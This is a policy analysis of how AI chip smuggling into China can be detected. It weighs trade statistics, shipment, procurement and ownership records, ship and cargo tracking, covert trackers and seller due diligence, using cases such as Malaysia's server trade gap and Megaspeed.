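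Country-of-origin recording is harder to rule out as an innocent cause of gaps between countries' trade figures. Customs services generally attribute an import to the country where the goods were made, even if it arrives from somewhere else. Suppose a factory in the Malaysian state of Johor sells a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, which sends it on to Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia, so their figures differ even though everyone reported truthfully. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that trade through Hong Kong has traditionally made recorded US imports from China higher than the exports China reported.

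Malaysia makes servers. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began assembling server racks in Johor in 2023 and added motherboards in 2024, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). Super Micro began shipping from a new Johor plant at the end of 2024, with capacity for up to 5,000 racks a month.

A researcher could test this explanation by counting the servers that Malaysia recorded as exports to Hong Kong and Singapore and seeing how much of the gap closes. Even if all of it closed, the servers might still have needed a license, because American chip rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. That would depend on the chips inside, and many servers contain no restricted chips. Until April 2025, Nvidia could also sell China the H20, a weaker chip it had designed to comply with the controls, and Epoch AI puts China's imports of it at almost $18 billion. If manufacturers had installed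 a sixth of those chips in servers in Malaysia and shipped the servers through Hong Kong, those shipments could account for most of the gap. This is a supposition, but monthly figures could test it. The United States restricted H20 sales from April to July 2025, so the H20 could not easily explain a gap that kept growing in those months.

Recording imports by country of origin can also hide smuggling. If the importer declares the origin truthfully, a server built in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia should appear in China's figures as Taiwanese, and many of the servers in the Super Micro case would appear as American. The Malaysian gap could therefore include lawful trade and miss some of the smuggling through the country.

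Countries usually include re-exports, which are goods that enter their territory and leave again, in their export totals, but leave out goods that only change planes. So a server in transit at Kuala Lumpur airport might never appear in Malaysia's total. Many transit shipments are lawful, but a Malaysian customs official said the people behind the June shipment had listed Malaysia as a transit destination to get around restrictions.

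Product codes are the biggest problem. Most countries share the first six digits of a customs code and add their own digits after that. The codes describe the kind of machine, but none records total processing performance, which largely determines whether American controls apply. Researchers therefore use broad categories as proxies. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the code for processors and controllers to represent AI chips. World imports under that code were $304 billion in 2023, including processors for many ordinary devices.

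Individual countries use more detailed codes. *Trade in AI-Related Products*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, used a language model to sort the ten-digit American codes by whether AI data centers need the products. But the last four digits are specific to the United States, so the method can't match a Malaysian export to a Chinese import.

Two customs services can also classify the same server under different codes, one as a complete machine and the other as parts. Adding all computers and parts together would remove that error, but it would also include laptops and ordinary components, whose normal fluctuations could easily hide $3 billion of servers.

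Smuggling probably accounts for a substantial part of the gap. The gap runs in the direction smuggling would produce, Malaysian customs has found false declarations, and court cases describe smuggling through the same region. But lawful trade through Hong Kong and mismatched codes could plausibly account for a billion dollars or more, so $3.2 billion is a poor estimate of how much was smuggled.

### The surge of March 2025

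A sudden rise in one country's exports is even harder to interpret. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366% from $402 million a year earlier, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. The figure was $3.4 million in March 2023. The increase led to speculation that Malaysia had become a route for smuggling Nvidia chips into China.

It had other possible causes. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect that May and would have limited how many advanced chips Malaysia could buy, so companies had good reason to order early. Factories in Johor needed parts. Malaysia was also building data centers quickly. Approved investment in them reached 95.8 billion ringgit in the first half of 2026, compared with 1.25 billion in 2021, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026).

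By a rough calculation, the country could have used the equipment itself. At $227,000 each, $1.87 billion would buy about 8,000 servers. A server of this kind draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so together they would need up to about 80 megawatts before cooling. One month's imports would therefore take up about 6% of the 1.4 gigawatts of national data center capacity that Teoh reports for late 2026, though capacity was presumably smaller when the servers arrived.

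News reports also disagreed about what the figures measured. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives $2.4 billion for March, citing the same Taiwanese trade agency as Tom's Hardware, and describes similar trade as imports of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear* also calls the goods GPUs, and treats the rise as support for a lawyer's remark that Chinese companies can easily obtain restricted chips through local subsidiaries. An export total doesn't show who owns the buyers, so it can't support the remark, though the remark may well be right.

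Officials knew from the surge where to look, but they still needed to find out which companies had received the servers and whether those companies had anywhere to run them.

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, introduced in October 2026, has since made national totals easier to compare by combining customs records with domestic production figures. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Errors in customs records carry over into such estimates. A server that leaves Malaysia declared as "computer components" still counts toward Malaysia's share unless researchers correct for it.

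### Records of individual shipments

Shipment records can list the companies involved and sometimes the chip. C4ADS (2026), a report by a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Southeast Asian trade data, Chinese government records and corporate filings. In the trade data, it identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

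These records are much better evidence of diversion than a gap between national totals, because each one describes a particular consignment of restricted chips going to China or Hong Kong. But their total value is tiny. The Malaysian gap is about 240 times as large, even though it covers only one route and a shorter period. The average shipment in the C4ADS study was worth $268,000, a little more than the price of one server.

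Some of the trade in the Malaysian gap may be lawful, which would explain part of the difference. But even if the whole gap were smuggled chips, the C4ADS method would miss most of them. The researchers counted only chips that a document explicitly mentioned, so a server declared as "computer components" would not appear. Smugglers have also relabeled shipments as tea or toys, according to CNAS (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The method works best on exporters who wrote "H100" on a customs form, who were probably careless or didn't expect anyone to check. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

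All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an earlier report by a group of open-source researchers, had similar results. It found six shipments of A100 and H100 chips to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. One route ran from Etron Vietnam to Suzhou Etron Technologies in China. A person reading the shipment records would notice the shared name at once, but could not find it in a national total.

### What Chinese buyers put on record

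Documents from inside China can show that restricted chips arrived even when no shipping record mentions them. C4ADS found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products.

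C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes a contract awarded by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, that included four A100 chips for a communications management platform. It also reports that Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. The university had not yet awarded that contract, so the document shows only what it wanted to buy.

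A contract also doesn't show when a chip entered China. Nvidia could sell the A100 there until October 2022 and the A800 for another year, so a reseller may have held old stock or bought used cards. Earlier legal sales can't explain contracts for newer chips such as the B200, which Nvidia has never been allowed to sell in China.

Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, found many more buyers in a broader search of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records, and traced 374 companies involved in the trade. Some notices on official military procurement channels openly named Nvidia products. Costello concludes that the controls caused friction and shortages but did not end the military's access to American chips.

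Chinese tax invoices show that Sharetronic, a company that sells and rents AI servers, sold 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. That is about seven times the combined value of the 50 shipments in the C4ADS study. The invoices don't show which chips the servers contained or where Sharetronic got them, though every available chip option would have been subject to US controls at the time.

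Loan records filed in China list a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips as security for a $14 million loan in Shanghai, and a second record lists a GB200 server at the same facility, according to EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License*. But the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte says it shipped racks to Malaysia under an export license. Both accounts could be true if someone moved the equipment afterward. The borrower may also have listed equipment it didn't have in order to get the loan. Serial numbers could settle the question if the lender recorded them.

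### Megaspeed's imports and inventory

Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company in the December 2026 indictment, is the best example of what researchers can learn by comparing one company's records. Bloomberg reported that it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. According to Crypto News Navigator, the figures came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by Big Trade Data, a commercial service. More than half of the chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, its newest at the time.

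Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia did not find the other 50,000 or so GPUs, 37% of the imports, installed at these sites. They would be worth around $1.7 billion.

Nvidia says it has found no evidence of diversion. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's summary of the report. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

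Some of the 50,000 could have been in storage, awaiting power or in transit between sites, and one batch of Blackwell chips had arrived only the month before. But most of the Blackwell chips had arrived more than six months earlier, and Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of them in the data centers. Leaving so many of the newest chips idle for that long would be very expensive for a cloud company. Epoch AI still treats the missing chips as weaker evidence than an indictment, and its model of smuggling allows that none of them may have been diverted.

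The indictment doesn't show what happened to these chips. Prosecutors allege that other companies ordered servers on Megaspeed's behalf. Customs forms for those servers would presumably name the other companies, so the servers might not be among the 136,000 GPUs. Comparing imports with inventory works only for goods a company buys in its own name.

On paper, Megaspeed went from Chinese to Singaporean ownership in less than a year. It began as part of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, according to Thairath Online. Five months after the first American chip controls, 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company owned by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le. In November 2023 that company sold Megaspeed to a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, Megaspeed's chief executive.

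If a parent headquartered in China kept control after the sales, the imports would have needed a license even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. C4ADS found a web of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China, which is far from proof of control. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official in the Biden administration, said Megaspeed's ownership claims were among "many red flags" that should have made Nvidia's executives question the sales.

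These filings were at least partly available while Megaspeed was still buying. They would have given a seller reason to ask who was paying for billions of dollars of equipment, and the answer might have been more useful than counting servers later. But registries list legal owners, so someone holding shares for another person can appear as the owner without breaking any formal rule that an outsider could check. Ownership registers in the British Virgin Islands are also largely closed to the public.

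### Who sees the data, and when

The people who can see the most revealing records often see them too late, or have no reason to compare them.

| Record | Who can see it | When | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly customs totals | Anyone | Weeks to months after the goods move | Company names and chip models |
| Shipment records | Customs officers; for some countries, subscribers to commercial databases | Officers at filing, subscribers later | Goods under false descriptions |
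| Chinese procurement, tax and loan records | Researchers who can find or buy them | Usually after the chips are in China | The route into China |
| Company registries | Anyone in some countries, few outsiders in others | After a company files a change | People who control a company through others |
| Inventory in data centers | The operator, and sellers or officials who visit | At each visit | Equipment kept elsewhere |

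Monthly totals can appear fairly quickly, but a server shipped in October could have been running in China for weeks by the time Malaysia released its October 2026 figures on November 20, the date given in Xinhua's *Malaysia's exports surge 61.1 pct in October to record high* (2026). The totals are also so large that smuggling hardly affects them. Malaysia's exports of electrical and electronic products were 58.5 billion ringgit (about $14 billion) higher than in October 2025, an increase more than four times the whole server gap for 2024 and 2025.

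An alert based on mirror statistics would need China's import declarations as soon as they were filed. China has little reason to share them with governments trying to keep chips out of the country, and even if it did, many would be filed after the goods had landed. China could also stop publishing the detailed totals.

Malaysia could build a more practical alert from its own records. Since July 2025 it has required a permit for American AI chips to leave the country. Its customs service could flag any outgoing shipment from a company that had recently imported AI servers, or any box of "computer components" that was unusually heavy and valuable. Officers could open flagged shipments before they left by plane. A smuggler could respond by exporting through a new company or understating the value. Officers would also get many false alarms, because Malaysia ships so many real components. Still,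 the customs service already receives the necessary information in time, and the two seizures in 2026 show that its officers can act on a suspicious shipment.

In March 2025, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, then trade minister Zafrul Aziz said in an interview described by Fortune (2025). But in November 2026, about a year after Bloomberg published Megaspeed's import figures, Malaysia's trade ministry was still checking with customs whether "any of the chips brought into Malaysia have since been re-exported", according to Teoh. Three days earlier, the trade minister had said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. The ministry denied that it had cleared Megaspeed. Singapore said it had received "limited information or assistance" from the United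 States in its own inquiry.

Monthly data could be more useful for stopping a company's next order than for stopping a shipment already under way. Megaspeed built up its imports over more than two years. Someone who compared them each month with the power and floor space of its data centers could have seen it accumulating chips beyond what those sites could run, and Nvidia could have refused further sales until Megaspeed accounted for the chips it already had.

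## Ship and cargo tracking, including switched-off location systems

Tracking data show where a ship, aircraft or container went, rather than what companies declared to customs. Investigators of oil and arms smuggling have used ship tracking for years, paying particular attention to gaps that appear when a crew switches off the ship's location broadcasts. Ship tracking is much less useful for AI chips, which are so valuable for their weight that smugglers rarely need a ship.

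### What ships broadcast

The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio system by which ships broadcast their identity and position, originally to avoid collisions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, requires it on all passenger ships, on other ships of at least 300 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) that sail internationally, and on cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage that don't. Ships that carry AIS must keep it on, according to IMO's *AIS transponders*, except where international rules protect navigational information. The Government of Canada's *Section 3. Which Ships use the Automatic Identification System?* adds that a ship may have its transponder off "in accordance with the master's professional judgement". A ship that isn't broadcasting is therefore not necessarily breaking any rule.

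A large ship transmits its position every 2 to 10 seconds while under way and every 3 minutes at anchor. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Class A AIS Position Report (Messages 1, 2, and 3)* says each message contains an identification number, latitude and longitude, speed, course and a status such as "moored". Every six minutes, a longer message adds the ship's name, dimensions, destination, expected arrival time and draught (how deep the hull sits in the water). The only information about cargo is a two-digit code for the type of ship, which can also indicate dangerous goods. Draught can reveal that a tanker has loaded oil, but it is reported in steps of ten centimeters, so a few tonnes of servers would not change the reported figure.

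Stations on shore pick up these broadcasts within radio range, usually some tens of nautical miles. Satellites receive them farther out. Ships near one another automatically take turns transmitting, but a satellite covers a vast area and receives messages from ships too far apart to coordinate, so those messages can collide. Reception from space is therefore often worst where traffic is heaviest.

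### Why a ship disappears

A ship can disappear from AIS data because its crew switched the system off or because nobody received its signal. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022), the best-known attempt to tell these cases apart, analyzed 3.7 billion AIS messages that fishing vessels sent from 2017 through 2019.

The researchers first excluded gaps whose cause they could not judge. These included all gaps within 50 nautical miles of shore, where signals interfere and tracking switches from shore stations to satellites. They also excluded areas where satellites normally received ten or fewer positions per vessel per day, and gaps shorter than 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies too much over shorter periods. For the remaining gaps, they considered poor reception an unlikely explanation if satellites had received at least 14 positions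 from the vessel in the 12 hours before it went silent.

The method identified 55,368 suspected switch-offs by 5,269 vessels, which hid up to 6% of fishing vessel activity in the waters studied. On a test set of known cases, 86% of the signal gaps it labeled deliberate were deliberate, and it mislabeled 3.72% of the gaps that were not deliberate.

Deliberate gaps in location signals were common near the edges of other countries' fishing zones and near refrigerated ships that might have been taking on catch. One vessel, the Oyang 77, stopped transmitting its location nine times beside Argentina's zone before the coast guard caught it fishing illegally. But crews also switched off their location systems to hide good fishing grounds from competitors or to hide from pirates. One cluster of gaps was off Alaska, where US authorities could still follow the boats through a separate government system.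 The method is fairly good at detecting deliberate gaps but provides much weaker evidence of the reasons for them.

Radar satellites offer an independent check because they detect ships whether or not they transmit their location. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared radar images from 2017 through 2021 with 53 billion AIS positions and found that 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. The share was 21% to 30% for the ships that matter more to trade controls, mainly transport and energy vessels.

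Those figures may overstate the share of ships that are hiding, because most of the missing transport and energy vessels were in Asian waters with poor satellite reception. Paolo and colleagues think many of them may have been broadcasting normally. The radar also cannot follow a voyage. Its two satellites together covered a typical stretch of coast about once every six days, and one stopped working in December 2021.

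Some companies sell a faster check, which uses satellites to locate ships by the radio signals from their radar and other equipment. The satellites can return about every three hours and place a ship to within about a kilometer, but they can't identify it. An analyst has to match each detection to an AIS track, and a detection that matches none may be a ship with its AIS off. Grimm, Jongman and colleagues (2026), in *Pairing AIS with RF*, tested matching methods on simulated detections of cargo ships. When several ships were possible matches, a simple method that compared distance and time chose the right one in 90% of cases, more often than the more elaborate statistical model they designed. Accuracy on real detections is probably lower, because they removed tracks with gaps and implausible speeds before the test.

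Instead of switching off AIS, a crew can broadcast a false position. AIS has no way to verify who sent a message or whether someone altered it (*Data integrity vs. inference accuracy in large AIS datasets*, 2025). Analysts look for movements no ship could make, such as a jump of hundreds of kilometers in a few minutes. But faults can produce the same jump, for example when ships share an identification number or equipment resends old messages (*AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation*, 2026). Jamming of satellite navigation can also shift reported positions, though it tends to affect many ships in the same area at once. A single ship whose reported position conflicts with a radar image is much more suspicious.

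### How many innocent gaps there are

An alarm that reacts to every gap in a ship's location messages would be useless near a port. Grimm and colleagues examined cargo ships along the US coast in January 2024. After they removed stationary ships and implausible speeds, 1,368 tracks remained. One percent of the intervals between messages were longer than about nine minutes, and splitting the tracks at these gaps produced 16,727 usable segments. Each track therefore had at least 11 such gaps on average that month. Poor reception and faulty equipment presumably caused most of them.

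In the radar study, Paolo and colleagues detected about 63,300 vessels worldwide at any given moment, a little over half of them non-fishing vessels. If 21% to 30% of the non-fishing vessels were missing from public AIS data, an alarm for untracked ships would have flagged roughly 7,000 to 11,000 transport and energy vessels at once.

Even a low error rate produces mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose 10,000 gaps meet the conditions set by Welch and colleagues and 100 of them are deliberate. A method with their false-positive rate of 3.72% that caught all 100 would also flag about 370 gaps that were not deliberate, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. The 86% they measured applies to a test set in which deliberate gaps were presumably much more common. Raising the threshold to 12 hours helps, but two ships can meet and transfer cargo in less time.

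Ships are even harder to track in ports. *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* (2026) describes a major difficulty in telling whether a ship that had stopped transmitting had left the bay and come back or had stayed at its berth. Some ships switch off their location systems while moored, although they are supposed to keep transmitting.

### Where ship tracking works

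Ship tracking works best when analysts already suspect a particular ship and contraband makes up most of its cargo. Grimm and colleagues cite a Malaysian-flagged tanker that was found in July 2023 to have faked its position while loading and transferring Iranian oil. They also cite tankers that the Finnish Coast Guard reported in late 2024 for faking their positions to hide visits to Russian ports. A tanker has to stop at a terminal or beside another ship to load or transfer oil, and satellites can photograph it there.

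Arms shipments from North Korea to Russia left similar evidence. In October 2023, the White House published satellite images of shipping containers. It said they held military equipment and munitions and that the Russian-flagged ship Angara had carried them from North Korea. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, traced such voyages in satellite images even though the ships were not broadcasting AIS. The images showed the ship, the two ports and the containers, but not what was inside the containers, so the claim about munitions also depended on intelligence and, later, on debris found in Ukraine.

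US advisories to companies draw on cases like these. In December 2023, five US departments told shipping companies, freight forwarders and others to watch for manipulated location data, false cargo documents, transfers between ships and unusual routes. False documents and unusual routes are useful warning signs for chip shipments too. Manipulated location data and transfers between ships help only if the chips travel by ship, and a rough calculation suggests they usually don't.

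### What 140,000 chips weigh

The Center for a New American Security's central estimate is that smugglers brought 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. If all of them traveled in eight-chip servers, that would be 17,500 servers. Nvidia gives a packed weight of about 170 kilograms for its DGX H100, an eight-chip server, so 17,500 of them would weigh about 3,000 tonnes. A Boeing 777 freighter carries roughly 100 tonnes, so about 30 full flights could carry them all, or a few more if the boxes left space unused.

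*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites a higher estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together, which is still only about one full freighter a week. The table below applies the same weight to each case. The values are based on the $227,000 per server from the failed order by Zheng's group, except for the Super Micro shipments and the two Malaysian seizures, which have their own values.

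| Quantity | Servers | Packed weight | Full freighter flights | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140,000 chips (2024) | 17,500 | 3,000 tonnes | 30 | $4.0 billion |
| 450,000 chips (2024–2025) | 56,250 | 9,600 tonnes | 96 | $12.8 billion |
| Super Micro shipments, spring 2025 (alleged) | About 2,250 | 380 tonnes | 4 | $510 million |
| Malaysian seizure, June 2026 | 72 | 12 tonnes | Part of one | $13 million |
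| Malaysian seizure, October 2026 | 30 | 5 tonnes | Part of one | $12 million |

Hong Kong's airport handles more than four million tonnes of cargo a year, so the 3,000 tonnes would be less than a tenth of one percent of its traffic. By sea, the same servers would fit into a few hundred containers, a small part of one large ship's load. Even a perfect record of that ship's voyage would not show which containers held the servers.

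The high price of servers also pushes smugglers toward air freight. At $227,000, a packed server is worth about $1,300 per kilogram, compared with about 50 cents for crude oil at $70 a barrel. Even at a high estimate of $10 per kilogram, flying the server would cost $1,700, less than 1% of its price. Sending it by sea could easily cost more, because if a server loses a third of its value in a year, three extra weeks in transit cost the owner about $4,400.

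Chips removed from servers are even easier to hide. Harithas (2024) calculates in *Chip Export Control* that a small FedEx freight box could hold 609 H100s. At his figure of $40,000 each, they would be worth about $24 million. About 230 boxes would hold all 140,000 chips. The buyer would then have to build servers around them, which may be why the largest known schemes moved complete machines.

Smaller quantities can also cross by land. In March 2023, customs officers at Gongbei, the crossing from Macau into mainland China, caught a man with 239 processors wrapped around his abdomen and legs. Harithas considers such couriers the smuggling method most likely to fail, and servers are too big to hide on the body. Trucks could carry many servers from Hong Kong to Shenzhen, but under the American rules the violation would already have occurred when the goods arrived in Hong Kong.

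Sea tracking matters more for goods that are bulky or cheap for their weight. Harithas contrasts chips with the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine used to make the most advanced ones. The machine costs $350 million and needs 13 truck-sized containers and 250 crates. Its maker would also notice if one went missing, because the machine needs the maker's regular support. Sea tracking also matters for ordinary electronics and machine tools bound for Russia, since many cost too little to justify air freight. If a container's papers name a buyer in Central Asia but port records show it was unloaded at a Russian port, AIS can confirm that the ship called there. Goods that enter Russia by truck or rail leave no AIS record.

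### Following planes and containers

Aircraft have a system similar to AIS. Most airliners and freighters broadcast their identity, position, altitude and speed, and websites publish their tracks. An unusual charter flight from Kuala Lumpur to a Chinese city might stand out, but much air cargo travels on scheduled freighters and in the holds of passenger planes. The 30 servers that Malaysia seized in October 2026 would have weighed about 5 tonnes, so a smuggler would not need to charter a plane or switch off a transponder to move them. The flight would be lawful and publicly tracked, and the evidence of smuggling would be in the air waybill, which is not public.

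Container tracking can locate goods more precisely than ship tracking. Carriers record each container's number when they load and unload it, and some containers have devices that report their position or whether someone has opened the doors. This can reveal that a container went to the wrong port, but it can't show where the goods go after someone unpacks them. In the Super Micro case, container records would have shown a completed delivery, because the alleged repacking happened afterward.

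Harithas proposes closing this gap with digital waybills, which would be harder to forge, and with pre-approved logistics companies, which would report to BIS every month on any consignment that had not arrived within two to four weeks. The reports should catch goods that disappear on the way to the declared buyer, but they would probably have missed the servers that Super Micro delivered to Company-1, because those arrived and were moved on afterward. Like monthly trade data, the reports would mainly help to stop the next order.

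### Transshipment hubs and free-trade zones

A transshipment hub is a port or airport where goods change ships or planes on the way to another country. Many hubs have free-trade zones, where companies can store and repack goods without formally importing them or paying duty. These zones save honest traders a lot of money, but they also let smugglers change a server's papers while it is in a warehouse.

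Invoices can also mislead investigators because the billing country may not be where the goods are shipped. According to Fortune, about 18% of Nvidia's revenue in early 2025 came from customers that used Singapore as their billing location, but only 1% to 2% came from goods shipped there. Billing through Singapore is lawful and common, but an investigator who started from the invoices would have looked in the wrong country for most of the chips billed there.

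The two Malaysian seizures described earlier took place in such a zone, at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The 72 servers in the June 2026 shipment had arrived by air, according to The Straits Times, and they and the 30 servers found in October were due to leave for another Asian country. Malaysian customs believes the same smuggling group was behind both shipments. The goods had never formally entered Malaysia, but Fortune reports that the country's permit rule for American AI chips covers transit and transshipment as well as exports. Without that coverage, a false declaration might have been the officers' only grounds for acting.

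AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that officials have linked at least five cases to the group, with seizures of more than 100 million ringgit in total. The June and October shipments were worth about 102 million ringgit, so the other cases were probably much smaller. The group lost 72 servers and tried the same airport again four months later with a similar false description, so it presumably expected most of its shipments to get through. The two seizures totalled 102 servers, about 0.6% of the 17,500 in the calculation above, though they happened in a later year.

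Harithas argues that tracing illicit goods becomes impractical once they leave the port of origin and enter a transshipment network, and that each added tactic further increases the smuggler's chance of escaping detection. That seems right about reconstructing a route afterward, since each stop can add paperwork held by another country. But each stop also gives another set of officers a chance to open the shipment, as some did in Malaysia, so a longer route helps smugglers mainly if it runs through places where officers don't inspect the cargo.

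The customs alert suggested earlier for Malaysia could also match departures with arrivals by weight. A smuggler can change the description of a shipment of 72 servers between flights, but the servers will still weigh about 12 tonnes. Software could flag outgoing consignments that match a recent arrival in weight and number of pieces but have a different description or recipient. Splitting a shipment would weaken the match, and legitimate resales inside the zone would also set off the alert.

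### Trackers hidden in shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had also secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they considered at high risk of diversion to China. The report, carried by Maritime Professional as *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), cites two people with direct knowledge of the practice and five others in the server supply chain who knew of it. BIS is typically involved, sometimes with Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI. Reuters could not determine how often US authorities use trackers on chips.

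A 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the outside of the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and in the servers. The sources did not explain this arrangement, but the large trackers may have been partly a decoy, since someone who finds an obvious tracker might stop searching.

US agents have put trackers in shipments since at least 1985, when customs officers intercepted a crate of controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and installed one under a search warrant. Agents can sometimes install a tracker with only administrative approval, but a warrant makes it easier to use the data as evidence in a criminal trial. They only sometimes tell the company shipping the goods about the tracker.

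Smugglers know about the trackers. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly search diverted servers for them. In the ALX Solutions case, an unnamed conspirator allegedly warned one of the defendants about a batch of servers with H200 chips: "Pay attention to see if there is a tracker on it". Opening thousands of servers without damaging them would take a lot of time, but a careful group can search them at the first warehouse, before the goods go anywhere incriminating.

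Unlike AIS and container records, a tracker can follow a server after someone has changed its box, papers and owner. If the tracker reported from a transshipment airport, local customs officers could intercept the server if they acted before the next flight. American agents have no power to seize goods there themselves. Officials also have to suspect a shipment before they install a tracker, so the devices can prove a suspected diversion but rarely reveal an unknown one. Even if a smuggler finds and destroys a tracker, its last signal may give investigators the address of the warehouse where the smugglers opened the boxes.

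## Customer checks and bank records

The seller and the bank that handles the payment see a deal while it is still being arranged, so they can notice something wrong before agents have any reason to hide a tracker in the shipment. Their checks can stop a shipment, but both earn money when the deal goes ahead.

### What a seller does before shipping

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 250 eight-chip AI servers, worth about $57 million at the price in the failed order by Zheng's group. The seller's compliance staff first ask for the buyer's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. Most exporters do little more than collect this information, according to Avellar and Grunewald, though some compare it with the local business registry.

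Software then compares the names and addresses with government lists. Besides the Entity List, BIS publishes lists of people it has barred from exporting, companies it could not verify, and military end users. The Treasury Department has its own sanctions lists. Chinese names can have several spellings in English, so the software also looks for near matches. An employee has to clear each one.

The seller next needs to find out who owns the buyer. For AI chips, this means identifying the ultimate parent company, because a parent headquartered in China triggers a license requirement. Services such as WireScreen and AEB can automate parts of the screening and ownership research, but they depend on the records they can obtain, so the gaps in company registries described earlier also affect them.

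Staff should also ask whether the order makes sense for the buyer's business. At about 10 kilowatts each, the 250 servers would need up to 2.5 megawatts before cooling, so the seller can ask for the data center's address and proof of its power supply. In May 2025 guidance, BIS identified inadequate power, cooling or space as a sign of possible diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. This check is useful even when the seller can't find out who secretly owns the buyer.

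However, a real data center doesn't prove that the servers will stay there. Avellar and Grunewald give a low effectiveness rating to checking whether an order fits the customer's line of business, because a smuggler can set up or buy a company whose business would explain the order. The check should have caught Janford, which presented itself as a real estate company, but Megaspeed would have passed easily because a cloud company is the kind of business that buys thousands of AI servers.

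A seller that sees a red flag has to resolve it before shipping. It might ask why a company in Hong Kong is paying for servers bound for Malaysia, and check the answer by reviewing a contract or visiting the site. If the explanation doesn't hold up, the seller should refuse the order or apply to BIS for a license. The EAR generally do not require the seller to warn other sellers, so a rejected buyer can try another one.

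### Why list screening misses new companies

The founders of ALX Solutions, the California company described earlier, formed it 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips it allegedly smuggled, according to Morrison Foerster. The company was too new to have been on any list. BIS adds a company to the Entity List only after officials gather evidence against it and several government departments consider the case. Registering a new company takes days and usually costs far less than one server.

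Lists still have some value because they prevent a known smuggler or military laboratory from ordering in its own name and force it to use a company with no trading history. A large order from a company founded last month is a warning sign in itself. But many honest AI cloud companies are also new, so a seller that refused every new company would lose a lot of lawful business.

Subsidiaries are another gap. BIS has paused its Affiliates Rule, which would narrow the gap by extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* explains that the Treasury has long applied its main sanctions in a similar way.

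The rule covers direct and indirect ownership and adds together the shares of different restricted owners, according to JD Supra's *One-Year Suspension of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities*. If one listed company owns 30% of a buyer and another owns 25%, the buyer needs a license for the same items as its owners. Restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the buyer, the rule covers the buyer even though the listed company's economic share is only 30%.

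A seller that knew a listed company was one of its customer's owners would have to find out how large the company's stake was. If the seller couldn't, it would need to apply for a license or drop the sale. At present, sellers can lawfully ship to many subsidiaries of listed companies, though a listed parent is still a reason to ask where the goods are going.

The Affiliates Rule is on hold through January 10, 2027, because BIS extended the pause in November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). BIS gave no reason for the extension in its notice. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) describes the original pause as part of a trade deal between the United States and China.

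The Affiliates Rule would help most with corporate groups that openly own their subsidiaries. It would help much less with front companies, whose owners on paper are usually private individuals with no listed company behind them. It would also make little difference for AI chips going to Chinese subsidiaries, because those shipments already need a license wherever the subsidiary is located.

### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

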